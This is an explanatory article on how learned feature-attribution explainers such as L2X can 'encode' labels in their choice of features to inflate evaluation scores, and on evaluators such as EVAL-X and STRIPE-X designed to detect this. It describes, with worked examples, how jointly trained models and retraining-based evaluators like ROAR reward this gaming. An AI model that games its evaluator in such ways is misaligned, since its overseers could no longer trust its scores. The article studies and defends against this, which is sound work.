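# Evaluators that resist label encoding by learned feature-attribution explainers

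## Learned explainers and the scores they are trained on

A feature-attribution explainer is a program that marks the parts of an input that account for a label, such as the words that make a film review negative or the region of a chest X-ray associated with an enlarged heart. Some explainers are neural networks trained on a dataset to maximize a score. The usual score measures how well a second model predicts the label from the marked parts alone. A known flaw of this score is that an explainer can raise it by encoding the label in its choice of parts, regardless of what those parts contain.

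Researchers have therefore built evaluators designed to stop explainers from scoring well by encoding the label. An evaluator is a model or score that judges an explanation by how well it predicts the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X, and *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) extended it into STRIPE-X.

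### Choosing a subset of the inputs

Many attribution methods return a number for every feature, such as a pixel, word or lab value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, reserves the word "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions, typically a vector of real numbers. The explainers that EVAL-X evaluates instead select a subset of the features. Jethani and colleagues define the goal as finding the smallest subset for which the label probabilities given that subset equal those given the full input. A vector of contributions can also be turned into a subset by setting a threshold.

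Searching for the best subset by brute force is infeasible for all but tiny inputs, because N features have 2^N subsets. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, few enough that Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model on each as a check, but a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about 10^236. Practical methods therefore try only a sample of subsets. The widely used LIME and SHAP fit a simple linear model around each input by querying the classifier on many altered copies of it, while occlusion methods cover up one part after another and rerun the classifier each time. These methods must repeat all of this work for each new input. Gradient-based methods are much faster, but Jethani and colleagues point to tests in which the importance estimates from such methods were often no better than a random assignment.

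In *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, Jethani describes working with electrocardiograms, which vary so much that each trace needed its own explanation. Producing these explanations took too long for use in a clinic.

An amortized explainer does most of its computation in advance. Its developers train one model once, over a whole dataset, and it then explains any new input in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, IJCAI 2025) reports that its explainer took 7.0 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions of an image classifier, while three methods that query the classifier afresh for each image took between 260 and 313 seconds on the same machine. Training on 1.3 million images took about five hours on one graphics processor, so by these figures the time saved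 exceeds the training time after some 60,000 to 70,000 images. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.016 seconds per image for its amortized explainer, against 13.6 seconds for a method that optimizes each explanation separately. The drawback is that every new classifier needs a newly trained explainer.

### The mask and the values

The selector is the part of an amortized explainer that decides which features to keep. It outputs a selection, or mask, written v or e(x), which is a list with a 1 for every kept feature and a 0 for every dropped one. The values, written x_v, are the contents of the kept features. If an input has features (a, b, c) and the mask is (0, 1, 1), the values are the contents of b and c.

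Puli and colleagues treat an explanation as the mask and the values together. They keep the mask because the same number can mean different things for different features. For example, a heart rate above 110 occurs in healthy patients, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

The predictor, the model that guesses the label from the explanation, usually expects inputs of a fixed length, so something has to replace each dropped feature. Jethani and colleagues use a mask token, a symbol chosen to lie outside the range of every feature. If they used zero instead, the predictor could not tell a dropped bit from a bit that equals 0. For example, keeping only the first bit of (1, 0, 1) would give (1, 0, 0), which is also a valid complete input. With a mask token, written here as a question mark, the result is (1, ?, ?), which cannot be confused with a complete input.

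But because the token never occurs in the data, its positions show exactly which features the selector dropped. Any model that receives the masked input therefore receives both the values of the remaining features and the mask.

### The common objective

Jethani and colleagues write down a training objective that covers several explainers of this kind. Training adjusts the selector so as to maximize

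E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ·R(s) ]

where x is an input, y is its label, s is a mask that the selector draws for x, and m(x, s) is the masked input. The predictor q turns the masked input into a probability for each possible label, and E is the average over the dataset and over the masks. Since a yes-or-no choice has no slope for gradient-based training to follow, the selector outputs probabilities over masks, and training samples masks from them.

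The first term is the log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives 0 nats, the maximum. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.105 and 0.1 gives −2.303, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The second term keeps explanations short. R(s) usually counts the kept features, and λ sets the penalty for each. Some methods replace the penalty with a fixed cap on the count.

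Recent explainers are trained on different scores. Pan and colleagues reward a mask with the classifier's output on the masked input divided by the number of features kept. Schinagl and colleagues train a pixel importance map on how quickly the classifier's confidence falls when the top-ranked regions are removed and how quickly it rises when they are restored. They also average the map over blocks of pixels during training, because optimizing the score pixel by pixel could exploit quirks of the classifier. With these scores, as with the formula above, training favors whatever explanations score well.

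The formula does not specify where the predictor comes from. It could be a classifier already trained on complete inputs, but such a classifier was not trained on the mask token and may behave oddly on inputs that contain it. The much-cited explainers L2X and INVASE instead train a new predictor jointly with the selector. Researchers are still developing this design. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) also learn selection and prediction under a single objective, and they list information leakage among the problems of earlier selector-predictor pairs.

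### A three-bit example

Puli and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs a, b and c are three fair coin flips, so the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The label equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, except that with probability 0.1 it takes the opposite value.

| a | b | c | bit that the label copies | probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |
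| 0 | 0 | 1 | a | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.9 |

The bit c is a control-flow feature, an input that determines which other inputs the label depends on. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, cardiac imaging is the input to use for predicting death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows only the imaging leaves out the troponin level that made the imaging relevant.

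Two reference scores follow from the table, leaving the price λ aside. Suppose first that the predictor sees nothing. The last column averages 0.5, so the best it can do is to give each label a probability of 0.5, and it earns log 0.5 = −0.693 nats every time. Now let it see all three bits. It can look up the bit that the label copies and give that bit's value a probability of 0.9. It is right nine times in ten, and its average score is

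0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325 nats.

No predictor can score higher on average, because the remaining error comes from a random switch that the inputs do not reveal. The bit c and whichever of a and b it points to are enough to reach this maximum. With a penalty of λ per feature, showing those two bits scores better than showing nothing as long as λ is below 0.184, half the gap between the reference scores. A predictor that relies on a misleading bit can score below the lower reference score of −0.693.

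The evaluators rely on three quantities from information theory that describe the same gap. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and equals the average of minus the log-probability of the outcome under its true distribution. The label's entropy is 0.693 nats without the inputs and 0.325 nats given them, which are the reference scores with the sign reversed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with q when the outcomes follow p, and it is zero only when the two agree. Predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9 loses 0.368 nats on average, which is the difference between the reference scores of −0.325 and −0.693.

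Conditional mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one variable from learning a second when a third is already known. On its own, the control-flow bit c carries no information about the label, which averages 0.5 over the four rows with c = 1 and over the four with c = 0. But c is informative once a is known. The label equals a with probability 0.7, so knowing a alone leaves an entropy of 0.611 nats. Learning c then lowers the entropy to 0.325 in the half of cases where the label copies a, and raises it to 0.693 in the half where a is irrelevant. The average is 0.509, so c carries 0.102 nats about the label given a.

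### Explaining data and explaining a model

The objective can be used to explain either data or a model, and Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often blends the two. A data explanation identifies which inputs predict the label in the population, so y comes from the data. A model explanation identifies which inputs predict a trained model's output, so y comes from that model. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the right answer may differ.

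A badly trained classifier for the three-bit example might ignore b and c and always output a. If the labels come from this classifier, a predicts them perfectly and scores 0 nats, so an explanation of the model should show only a. With labels from the data, a alone scores −0.611, and an explanation that shows only a leaves out most of what predicts the label. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used, and the highest possible score also depends on them.

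### How the choice of features can give the label away

Puli and colleagues illustrate the flaw in the objective with a medical diagnosis. A patient has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold, and the explainer receives the full record of symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It shows the patient's height when the record makes pneumonia likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise.

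Neither height nor hair colour has any bearing on the diagnosis. But a predictor that has learned which one the selector shows for each diagnosis can answer "pneumonia" whenever a height appears and "cold" whenever a hair colour does. It will be right as often as a predictor with the whole record, because the selector has already made the diagnosis and encoded it in the mask. The answer depends only on which feature is shown, so changing the height from 160 to 190 centimetres has no effect, while hiding the height and showing the hair colour changes the answer from "pneumonia" to "cold".

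The penalty on features further favors label encoding. An explanation that doesn't encode the label might need a temperature, a white-cell count and a finding from the lungs, for a penalty of 3λ. Selecting only the height incurs a penalty of λ. If the predictor reaches the same log-likelihood with either selection, the height scores better on the objective.

Researchers call this encoding: the fact that certain features were selected gives more information about the label than their values do. The masked input contains both the mask and the values, and the log-likelihood rewards a correct prediction regardless of which of them produced it. The score therefore depends on the predictor used. A predictor that has learned how the explainer's selections relate to the label will give the selection of height a high score, while one that has learned only how height relates to pneumonia across patients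 in general will give it a low score.

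## A definition of encoding and two standards for detecting it

Encoding is easy to recognise with height and hair colour because everyone knows that neither bears on pneumonia. For most data, nobody knows in advance which features matter, so a general definition of encoding cannot rely on that knowledge. Puli and colleagues found examples of encoding in earlier work but no general account of what the examples had in common. Their definition compares the probability of the label given the selected values with its probability given both those values and the fact that the explainer selected them.

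### Separating the values from the fact of selection

Suppose that an explainer keeps the features in the mask v, and that these features have the values u. A person who sees this explanation learns that x_v = u, and also that the explainer chose v for this input. The converse holds too, since anyone who knows both facts can write down the explanation. In symbols,

{explanation is (v, u)} = {x_v = u} ∩ {e(x) = v}

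where ∩ means that both events occur. The selection indicator E_v equals 1 when the explainer chose v and 0 otherwise, so the identity gives

P(y | explanation is (v, u)) = P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1).

Without the second fact, the best available prediction is P(y | x_v = u), which averages over every input with those values, including inputs for which the explainer chose another mask. For a patient 170 centimetres tall, it is the share of all patients of that height who have pneumonia, including those for whom the explainer showed hair colour instead of height.

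An explainer encodes if, with probability above zero, it returns an explanation (v, u) for which the label y depends on E_v given x_v = u. If it does not encode, then for practically every explanation it returns,

P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1) = P(y | x_v = u).

Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property. A doctor who knows how the displayed values relate to the disease in the population can predict from such an explanation without knowing how the selector works.

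The definition is all-or-nothing, so an explainer that encodes on one input in a thousand counts as encoding, just like one that encodes on all of them. Measuring how much an explainer encodes requires a separate quantity, ENCODE-METER, which STRIPE-X uses.

### A two-part test

Puli and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to a pair of conditions that are easier to check. An explainer encodes exactly when, for some mask v that it sometimes chooses and some range of values u that occur with it, both of these hold:

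1. The values do not determine the selection: P(E_v = 1 | x_v = u) is less than 1.
2. The selection adds information about the label: P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1) differs from P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 0).

If the first condition fails, every input with the values u receives the mask v. The indicator is then constant, so learning its value cannot change a prediction. If only the second condition fails, the mask contains information beyond the values, but none that helps predict the label.

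A constant explainer shows the same features for every input, so it does not encode. In the three-bit example, where the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, an explainer that always shows a has E_v = 1 for every input.

The selection can also vary across inputs without encoding, provided that the displayed values account for the variation. For example, a selector might show a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0. Its mask depends on c, but c is always shown. Anyone who sees that a = 1 and c = 1 can infer that the selector would show a and c, so the mask adds no information beyond the displayed values.

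Puli and colleagues use a third case to show why the second condition is necessary. One input feature is pure noise, and the explainer shows the first feature when the noise is positive and the second when it is not. The displayed value does not determine the selection, so the first condition holds. But the noise is unrelated to the label and to the other features, so learning its sign does not change the label's probability. If the definition had only the first condition, this harmless explainer would count as encoding.

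### Position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish three forms of encoding from earlier work and show that their definition covers each one.

In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature reveals the label, regardless of the feature's value. The selector that shows height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold works this way. Suppose that half of all patients have pneumonia, that the full record determines the diagnosis, and that height is unrelated to it. Among patients 170 centimetres tall, the selector shows height for only half, so the value does not determine the selection. Every patient in that half has pneumonia and nobody in the other half does, so knowing whether height was selected is enough to determine the diagnosis. Jethani and colleagues observed this form of encoding in images of handwritten digits. They trained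 L2X to keep a single pixel per image, and its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness could not support that accuracy, but its position could, because an image has 784 pixel positions and only ten are needed to encode ten digits.

Prediction-based encoding is harder to spot because the selected features look relevant. The explainer predicts the label from the whole input, then selects the feature that, taken alone, points most strongly to that label. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews in which one adjective describes the film and another describes the reviewer's day. Given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the explainer correctly predicts that the review is negative. It then selects "terrible", even though the word describes the day, because "terrible" usually signals a bad review more strongly than "not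 great" does.

The two-part test exposes the problem when other reviews are included. "Terrible" is also the fourth word of "My day was terrible, but the movie was good" and "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great". If these three reviews are equally common, a reader who knows only that the fourth word is "terrible" should put the chance of a negative review at two thirds. The explainer shows that word for the two negative reviews and "good" for the positive one, so learning that it selected "terrible" makes a negative review certain. Choosing features in this way does not always encode the label. Puli and colleagues derive encoding under added assumptions, including that the selected value does not by itself determine the selection. If "terrible" only ever described films, its selection would add no information beyond the word itself.

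Marginal encoding occurs when the explainer uses a control-flow feature to choose what to show and then leaves that feature out. In the chest-pain example, a selector might use the troponin level to choose between cardiac imaging and a chest X-ray without showing the level itself. The imaging is relevant evidence, unlike a patient's height. But a doctor who sees the scan would assess the risk differently after learning how the selector chose it, because the choice reveals that the troponin was abnormal.

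In the three-bit example, a selector that shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0 meets both conditions. Suppose it shows a = 1. The selector shows a for only half of the inputs with a = 1, so the value does not determine the selection. In that half, c = 1 and the label is 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half, the label copies b and the probability is 0.5, so the probability across all inputs with a = 1 is 0.7. By symmetry, both conditions also hold when the selector shows b.

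The mask alone is unrelated to the label here, because it depends only on c, which is uninformative by itself. A check for correlation between masks and labels would therefore miss the encoding. The mask and label are dependent only when the selected value is known, so the definition conditions on x_v.

Hiding c also makes the explanations confusing. If c changes from 1 to 0 while a stays at 0 and b stays at 1, the explanation switches from "a = 0" to "b = 1" and the likely label changes from 0 to 1, even though a and b are the only bits that ever appear in an explanation. Puli and colleagues warn that a user may wrongly conclude that the inputs outside the selection are irrelevant, or may be unable to make sense of the switch.

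Ellinson and colleagues describe a broader group of features that a selector can hide, which they call switch features. A switch feature matters because of the range its value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A selector could show the temperature on cold days and drop it on warm ones, so that its absence would mean "warm". Jethani and colleagues had considered control-flow features whose branches each use a distinct set of other features. With a switch feature, the branches don't need distinct sets, because dropping the feature is itself the signal. The equivalent in the three-bit example is a selector that shows a and c when c = 1 but only b when c = 0. Its explanations hide nothing when c = 1, but it encodes when c = 0, which is half of the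 inputs and enough to meet the definition.

The table below applies the test to each of these selectors when the displayed data bit (a or b) equals 1. The bit d in the third row is an extra coin flip, independent of everything else.

| Selector | Chance of this selection, given the values | Chance that the label is 1, if selected | Chance that the label is 1, if not selected | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
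| always a | 1 | 0.7 | cannot occur | no |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 1 | 0.9 | cannot occur | no |
| a if d = 1, b if d = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes |
| a and c if c = 1, b alone if c = 0 (figures for b alone) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes |

With larger inputs, these probabilities have to be estimated from data. Puli and colleagues tried this on a version of the three-bit example with two added noise bits, using decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees trained on 1,000 samples predicted the selection from the selected values with 61% accuracy for a position-based explainer and 51% for both a prediction-based and a marginal one, so the values were far from determining the selection. The label's distribution also differed between selected and unselected cases for all three explainers, most for the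 position-based one.

### Two rival definitions

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) presented essentially the same condition a few months before Puli and colleagues did. It requires that, once the selected values are known, learning that a particular selector chose them does not change the label's distribution. The paper calls a violation "label leakage", a term other researchers use for explainers that receive the true label.

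Oosterhuis and colleagues add a second requirement, that the selection reveal nothing about the values of the features left out. They call violations feature leakage. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits. The selector shows the first bit for (1, 1), the second bit for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). Each input produces a different combination of mask and values, so a predictor that uses this rule can recover both bits and therefore the label, even though the selector hides five of the eight bits in the four inputs.

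Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both label leakage and feature leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. This rule is stricter than the definition of encoding. The selector in the table that uses the noise bit d breaks it, because showing a reveals that d = 1. The same selector would comply if it flipped its own coin instead of using d. Oosterhuis and colleagues also argue that one cannot realistically prevent label leakage without preventing feature leakage, since features and labels are usually correlated. This is a good reason to build selectors to the stricter rule, because designers seldom know which features are noise. As a test of existing explainers, however, the rule would reject some whose selections reveal nothing about the label.

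Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, count an explanation as encoding if the explainer that produced it used only the predicted label and had no other access to the prediction model. In their simplest example, an explainer shows a full stop when the predicted label is positive and a comma when it is negative. This is position-based encoding by either account, since punctuation has no bearing on sentiment.

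The two accounts disagree in other cases. The marginal selector in the three-bit example uses only c, never a predicted label, so the criterion of Hsia and colleagues does not apply to it. Conversely, suppose that every review contained exactly one of the words "good" and "bad", and that this word always determined the sentiment. An explainer could obtain the predicted label first and then look for the matching word. Hsia and colleagues would count this as encoding. Under the definition of Puli and colleagues it is not, because the displayed word already determines the label and the selection adds no further information about it. Their definition depends only on which features the explainer selects for which inputs, so it can be applied without knowing how the explainer works, unlike the criterion of Hsia and colleagues.

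### Weak and strong detection

The definition makes it possible to state what an evaluator should achieve. Puli and colleagues treat an evaluator as a function that takes an explainer and the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and returns a score, with higher scores being better. They propose two standards:

- **Weak detection:** every explainer that reaches the highest possible score is non-encoding.
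- **Strong detection:** every non-encoding explainer scores higher than every encoding one.

Strong detection implies weak detection. A constant explainer is non-encoding, so a non-encoding explainer always exists. Under a strong detector, that explainer scores higher than every encoding explainer, so no encoding explainer can get the highest score.

A weak detector can only show that an explainer with the highest possible score does not encode. Suppose a weak detector scores the three-bit example by average log-likelihood, where the maximum is −0.325 nats. An explainer that scores −0.325 does not encode, but one that scores −0.40 might either encode or simply omit useful information. The user also cannot rank two explainers that score below the maximum, because an explainer that encodes may score higher than one that does not.

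This is a serious limitation in practice. The highest possible score depends on the true label probabilities, which users of real data can only estimate. Users also tend to want short explanations, and a cap on the number of features can make the maximum score unattainable. With a cap of one bit, for example, an explanation cannot include both c and the bit it points to.

With a strong detector, the user can draw conclusions from scores below the maximum by comparing them with a reference. A constant explainer is the natural choice because anyone can build one and it never encodes. Any explainer that scores at least as high as the constant one does not encode either. If an explainer scores no higher than one known to encode, it must also encode. A score between the two references does not show whether the explainer encodes.

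The drawback of strong detection is that it puts avoiding encoding above everything else. In the three-bit example, a selector that always shows c gives the user no information about the label. A strong detector must still rank it above the marginal selector, which always shows the bit that the label copies, and above a selector that shows everything relevant on 999 inputs and encodes on the thousandth. This ranking suits someone screening explainers for encoding, but someone choosing the most informative of several imperfect explainers may reasonably want a different ranking.

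Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X meets the weak standard but not the strong one, and that STRIPE-X meets both if its penalty is large enough. The proofs assume that scores are computed from the true probabilities, so an evaluator that estimates those probabilities with a trained model can fail either standard.

### Explanations and properties outside the definition

The definition applies to explainers that either keep or drop each feature, but a label can also be hidden in graded scores or rankings. For example, an explainer might always mark both a and b as important, but give a the larger weight when the label is probably 1 and b the larger weight when it is probably 0. Thresholding the weights produces the same mask for every input, so the explainer passes the test, but a user who sees the weights can still infer the label from their order. Jethani and colleagues point to a similar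 risk in explainers that output the coefficients of a linear model for each input, since a trained network could encode the label in them.

Written explanations also fall outside the definition. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers who won a ski event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after her debut in 2021" in the question does little to explain how the model reached the answer, whereas a written rationale could state that three years after 2021 is 2024. But the wording of a rationale can also encode the answer, and Puli and colleagues leave extending the definition to free text for later work. They also leave open the case of an explainer that receives the true label along with the input.

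Whether an explainer encodes depends on which labels are being explained. The marginal selector, which shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, encodes when the labels come from the data but not when they are the outputs of the faulty classifier that always outputs a. When the selector shows a, the value of a already determines the classifier's output. When it shows b, neither the value of b nor the selection helps predict that output.

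Even when the labels are a model's outputs, the test does not show how the model computes them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its output, a description that Hsia and colleagues cite from Jacovi and Goldberg. Puli and colleagues note that nobody has yet formalized the idea. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement in two columns and a model uses only the first. An explainer that always shows the second column does not encode, and its explanations predict the model's output perfectly, but the model ignores that column.

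A non-encoding explanation is not necessarily useful. An explainer that shows only hair colour for every patient passes the test, because its selection never varies, but its users learn nothing about pneumonia from either the mask or the value. An evaluator therefore also has to measure how well the selected values predict the label, as both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X do.

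## Why evaluators fitted to the explainer's own selections reward encoding

A natural way to measure how well explanations predict the label is to train a predictor on them. With enough data, this predictor learns how the label depends on which features were selected as well as on their values, so its score includes any information about the label that the selection itself carries. This happens when an explainer trains its selector and predictor together, and when an evaluator retrains a classifier on inputs that an explainer has masked.

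### Training the selector and the predictor together

The jointly trained explainers L2X and INVASE limit the number of selected features in different ways. INVASE computes a separate probability of keeping each feature, decides at random whether to keep each one using that probability, and adds a penalty of λ for every feature kept. L2X makes k random draws from the features, so it selects at most k of them, and has no per-feature penalty. It uses a smooth approximation to the random draws so that gradients can pass through them.

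Jethani and colleagues attribute the problem to how the two networks adapt to each other. Suppose that early in training the selector keeps a certain corner pixel slightly more often for images of a 7. The predictor can then raise the probability of a 7 whenever that pixel appears. This makes the pixel a better choice for other 7s, since the objective does not favor pixels in the digit over those in the corner. The selector therefore keeps it more often, and the association grows stronger.

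### One pixel is enough for ten digits

Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with the number of kept features. Jethani and colleagues prove that a jointly trained explainer that maximizes its objective then never keeps more than one feature.

The proof counts masks. The number of masks that keep at most n of the D features is

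C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For n = 1 the sum is 1 + D, which exceeds K, so every class can have a mask of its own. The selector works out the class from the complete input and outputs the mask assigned to that class. The predictor looks up the mask and gives the corresponding class a probability of 1. The log-likelihood is then 0, its maximum, and a second feature could only add to the penalty.

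The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so there are 785 masks that select one pixel or none. The choice of mask can convey about 9.6 bits (log₂ 785), more than the 3.3 bits or so (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten digits. The code that uses the fewest pixels assigns the empty mask to one digit and a different single pixel to each of the other nine, for an average of 0.9 pixels per image if the digits are equally common.

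Training found such a code in the MNIST experiment, although the proof that one exists does not guarantee this. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on 60,000 images with caps from 1 to 200 pixels, then chose the smallest cap that kept accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% a network reached with complete images. The one-pixel cap qualified, with the 96.0% accuracy mentioned earlier, but EVAL-X, which never trains on L2X's masks, reached only 11.4% with the same pixels. Choosing the smallest adequate cap is common and reasonable, since people want short explanations, but here it selected the explainer with the most compact code.

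The other jointly trained explainers in the experiment encoded labels less consistently. BASE-X, which Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, encoded certain digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping a few pixels or none. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimization with so many features. Joint training therefore rewards encoding but does not always produce it, and better optimization makes the problem worse.

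A similar count applies when the input does not fully determine the label. The selector can then encode a probability instead of a class by having each mask stand for a different probability. For a yes-or-no label, the 785 masks with at most one pixel can convey the probability in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Allowing up to two pixels raises the number of masks to 307,721.

In the three-bit example, the label is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, so two masks are enough to encode which. A selector could show c when the probability is 0.9 and nothing when it is 0.1. The predictor would then reach the maximum of −0.325 nats, and the selector would keep only half a feature on average.

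### How joint training drops control-flow features

Jethani and colleagues prove a second result for labels that follow a decision tree, in which control-flow features determine the branch and each branch ends in a set of relevant features. They compare a selector that shows every feature along the branch with one that shows only the features at its end. If each branch ends in a different set, the mask identifies the branch. A jointly trained predictor can learn this correspondence and predict equally well with either selector, so for any λ above zero, the selector that leaves out the control-flow features scores better on the training objective.

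The three-bit example has two such branches, which end in a and b. The table gives the joint objective when the predictor has perfectly learned how each selector chooses features.

| Selector | Log-likelihood | Average number of features | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | −0.325 | 2 | −0.325 − 2λ |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.325 | 1 | −0.325 − λ |
| c if the label is probably 1, nothing otherwise | −0.325 | 0.5 | −0.325 − 0.5λ |

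The only selector here that does not encode has the worst score. The proof compares only two selectors, and the last row shows that another can score better than both. That selector may include the control-flow feature c, but only as a signal for the label. Finding c in an explanation therefore does not prove that the explainer is revealing how the label arises.

Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets with eleven features, one of which determined which of two formulas produced the label. In theory, neither L2X nor INVASE should ever keep this control-flow feature, but L2X kept it between 24% and 62% of the time, and INVASE between 38% and 47%. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's results to incomplete training. They attribute L2X's to its cap on the number of selected features, because an extra feature is not penalized as long as there is room for it.

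### Retraining on masked inputs

Researchers also test finished explanations by hiding the features that an explainer ranks highest and measuring how far a classifier's accuracy falls. But if the classifier was trained on complete images, its accuracy may fall either because the hidden pixels mattered or because masked images are unlike the images it was trained on.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. A classifier that recognized 76.68% of complete photographs from ImageNet recognized only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average color. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained much of the information, and most of the fall had come from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

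Their evaluator, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore adds a training step. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the explainer's scores and replaces a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. ROAR rates an explainer higher when accuracy falls further. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each explainer and each share of pixels because separate runs give slightly different models.

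They checked the method on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in ranked order, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative four were left to remove.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the new classifier trains on the explainer's masked inputs together with their labels, so it can learn any relation between the two. Jethani and colleagues object to ROAR because the retrained model can learn the predictions that the selector encoded in its masks.

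### The three-bit example under retraining

The effect depends on whether the new predictor receives the features the explainer selected or, as in ROAR, the ones it left out. When it receives the left-out features, a low log-likelihood counts in the explainer's favor. An ideally trained predictor never scores below −0.693 nats, the score it would get by ignoring its input.

The marginal encoder, which selects only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0, attains this best possible ROAR score. If c = 1, ROAR hides a and leaves b and c. The label copies a, and neither b nor c carries information about a, so the label's probability stays at 0.5. The same reasoning applies if c = 0, when ROAR hides b and leaves a and c. The mask reveals only the value of c, which is visible anyway. The remaining features are thus independent of the label, and the retrained predictor scores −0.693. Because an encoding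 explainer reaches the highest score, Puli and colleagues conclude that ROAR fails even weak detection.

An explanation scores well when the label has a high log-likelihood given the features the explainer kept. The predictor receives either a alone or b alone, and in both cases the label equals that bit with probability 0.9. The score is therefore −0.325, the same as with all three inputs.

The table extends both calculations to other selectors, assuming ideal retraining and a mask token for hidden features.

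| Selector | Encodes? | Score from leftover features (lower is better) | Score from kept features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three bits | no | −0.693 | −0.325 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | −0.693 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | −0.693 | −0.325 |
| a if the label is probably 1, b if it is probably 0 | yes | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| always a | no | −0.509 | −0.611 |
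| always c | no | −0.509 | −0.693 |

Retraining on the kept features gives every encoder in the table the maximum score. ROAR penalizes position-based encoding more, because the gap left by the hidden bit still reveals the label. But it does not distinguish the marginal encoder from the selector that openly shows c, and it ranks the marginal encoder above both of the selectors that show one fixed bit.

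Puli and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They assembled images from four patches, with a color on the left and two animals, each a cat or a dog, on the right. The label was the upper animal if the color was blue and the lower animal if it was red. On their scale for ROAR, higher is better and 0.69 is the score when the retrained network can only guess.

| Selector | Encodes? | ROAR score |
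|---|---|---|
| the color and the animal that it points to | no | 0.69 |
| only the animal that the color points to (marginal) | yes | 0.69 |
| the patch that best supports the prediction from the whole image (prediction-based) | yes | 0.69 |
| always the lower animal | no | 0.59 |
| the upper or lower color patch, depending on the label (position-based) | yes | 0.51 |

Two of the three encoders tie with the best explanation. The position-based encoder has the lowest score, as in the three-bit example, but an ideal predictor would have lowered it to 0, since the location of the missing patch determines the label. The retrained network evidently learned only part of the code, so how strongly ROAR penalizes such an encoder depends partly on how well the retraining goes.

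### Two versions of FRESH

Puli and colleagues extend their proof to FRESH, a method for text. They describe it as predicting the label from the inputs that the explainer did not select, like ROAR, except that it deletes the selected inputs instead of masking them. The original paper, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020), instead describes an extractor that picks snippets of text using any importance score and an independent network that predicts from those snippets alone. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) also describes the FRESH classifier as trained only on the extracted text. The published proof therefore covers a variant that uses the leftover text, and the original method needs a separate calculation.

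The original version of FRESH passes only the kept features to the predictor, so in the three-bit example the predictor would receive a single bit with no indication of whether it was a or b. With the marginal encoder, the predictor still gets the maximum score, −0.325, because the displayed bit is always the one that the label copies. The original FRESH therefore fails weak detection as well.

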